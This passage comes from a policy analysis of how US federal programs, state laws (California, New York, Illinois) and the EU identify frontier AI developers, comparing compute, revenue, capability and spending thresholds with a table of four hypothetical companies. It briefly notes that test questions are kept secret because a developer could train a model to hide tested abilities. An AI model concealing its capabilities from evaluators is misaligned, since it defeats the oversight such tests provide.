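A separate federal program reviews models before release. It began with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order required officials to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says companies "may" assess their models against the test.

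This program selects models by capability, so it would cover a model that reached the required level with 5 × 10^25 operations, which the state laws would miss. However, its focus on cyber capabilities is narrower than BIS's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The program might not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen, even though that model would meet BIS's definition.

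The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August and decided not to publish it. The public doesn't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes covered models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". If the classified threshold works that way, it rises as the best models improve, and has the same advantages and drawbacks for counting companies as a compute threshold set relative to the largest run.

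On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked President Trump to release the framework. Publication would help companies as well as researchers, because a small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily tell whether its next model will cross it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to hide the abilities being tested. That reason doesn't apply to the number of covered companies, which an official could publish without revealing the questions. A very small number, however, might make the companies easy to guess.

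The NSA may therefore have the closest thing to a federal list of developers. But participation is voluntary, and officials can classify a model's abilities only if they have tested it or have good information about it. Even a complete list of covered models would not include companies still planning their first model.

### Choosing companies by what they spend

The state laws select developers by compute, then use revenue to exclude the smaller ones. A company that does all its training below 10^26 operations is outside both tiers, even if it has $50 billion in annual revenue.

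In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for making the company itself the main object of regulation. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, or on computing, without first asking how much compute went into one model. (Ball now works at OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues.)

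They argue partly that a model's training compute is a poor and changing guide to its abilities. Anthropic's later disclosure of how many of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations strengthens this point. They also argue that many risks come from a company's conduct as a whole, which is poorly covered by a duty that starts with one finished model. A company's security may protect dozens of models and the research behind them, and its staff may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone decides to release it.

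A spending test would also help to find companies that plan to develop a model. A start-up has to pay for researchers and reserve chips before it has a model, so its spending could cross a threshold while its training compute and revenue were still zero. Reflection AI is paying SpaceX $150 million a month for chips, or $1.8 billion a year. A test set at $500 million in annual computing costs would include Reflection AI now, whereas a revenue test would not include it until it had enough revenue from customers.

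A test like this also includes companies with no dual-use foundation model. Meta spends heavily on systems that choose advertisements, and Tesla on software that drives cars. A law could count only spending on general-purpose models, but then accountants would have to divide the cost of shared chips and researchers between those models and other work. Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's and Meta's computing went to their AI labs. The companies have better records, but they would have an incentive to choose a method that put them below the threshold.

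If a cloud company buys $5 billion worth of chips and rents them all to Anthropic, both its purchase and Anthropic's rent are spending on AI computing. Counting both would identify a hardware holder as well as a developer, which could be useful, but a law meant for developers should count only what companies spend on their own models.

A dollar threshold also becomes less reliable as costs fall. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year, a developer can reproduce a $140 million training run for about $23 million the next year. A company that only wants to match last year's capabilities could then fall below the threshold while offering a model just as dangerous as before, though other companies might spend the savings on something more ambitious, as the leading ones clearly do.

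The most serious objection to a test based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model, and the test leaves such developers out by design. The California Legislature acknowledged this risk in SB 53's findings and added that more legislation may be needed if that happens. The case for a size test gets weaker as dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop. For a national count, a sensible compromise would be to include any company that meets either a spending test or a capability test, so that a small developer with an unusually strong model is counted.

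Company structure can also allow a developer to avoid a spending or revenue test. The state laws combine the revenue of companies under common control, so a parent cannot avoid the test by putting its lab in a subsidiary with no sales. But if three large companies each owned a third of a new lab and none controlled it, the laws would probably count only the lab's own revenue. The lab could then train a model with 10^27 operations without being a large developer.

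### Four companies under each scheme

The following comparison uses four imaginary companies:

- The large lab has $10 billion in revenue and sells models trained with more than 10^26 operations in all three states and in Europe.
- The start-up has no revenue and no product. It is halfway through a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips, and it spends $600 million a year on computing.
- The cloud company has $10 billion in revenue and has just bought a linked cluster of 100,000 H100s. It trains no models.
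- The chip maker has $200 billion in revenue and no reportable cluster. It spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, but its largest model took 4 × 10^24 operations and it plans nothing above 10^25.

For the White House accord, the table shows which real companies of each kind signed.

| Scheme | Large lab | Start-up | Cloud company | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's dropped 2024 proposal | Reports | Reports | Reports its cluster | Does not report |
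| California | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York and Illinois lists | On both | On neither | On neither | On neither |
| EU notification | Notifies | Probably not until it plans to sell in Europe | Does not notify | Does not notify |
| White House accord | Five signed | None signed | Only Google and SpaceX, which also develop models | Nvidia signed |
| Federal review of models | Likely covered | Possibly, once it has a model to test | Not covered | Unlikely |
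| Revenue above $500 million, with no compute test | Included | Not included | Included | Included |
| More than $500 million a year spent on its own AI research and computing | Included | Included | Probably not | Included |

The large lab is easy to find under every scheme. The cloud company is hard to find under most of them, because only BIS's proposal covered hardware. A revenue test would include the cloud company, but it would also include every supermarket chain and airline of the same size. The California, New York and Illinois schemes therefore don't help answer BIS's question about how many companies have the hardware to develop a dual-use foundation model.

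The start-up is the most worrying omission because it is training the kind of model BIS wanted to know about. California considers it a frontier developer, but it need not publish anything until it releases the model. The state might learn of it only from a whistleblower or a serious incident. New York and Illinois could easily fix this by making every frontier developer file the disclosure statement, whatever its revenue, and charging the smaller ones no fee. The form mainly requires names, addresses and owners, which a company able to pay for such a large training run could provide in an afternoon.
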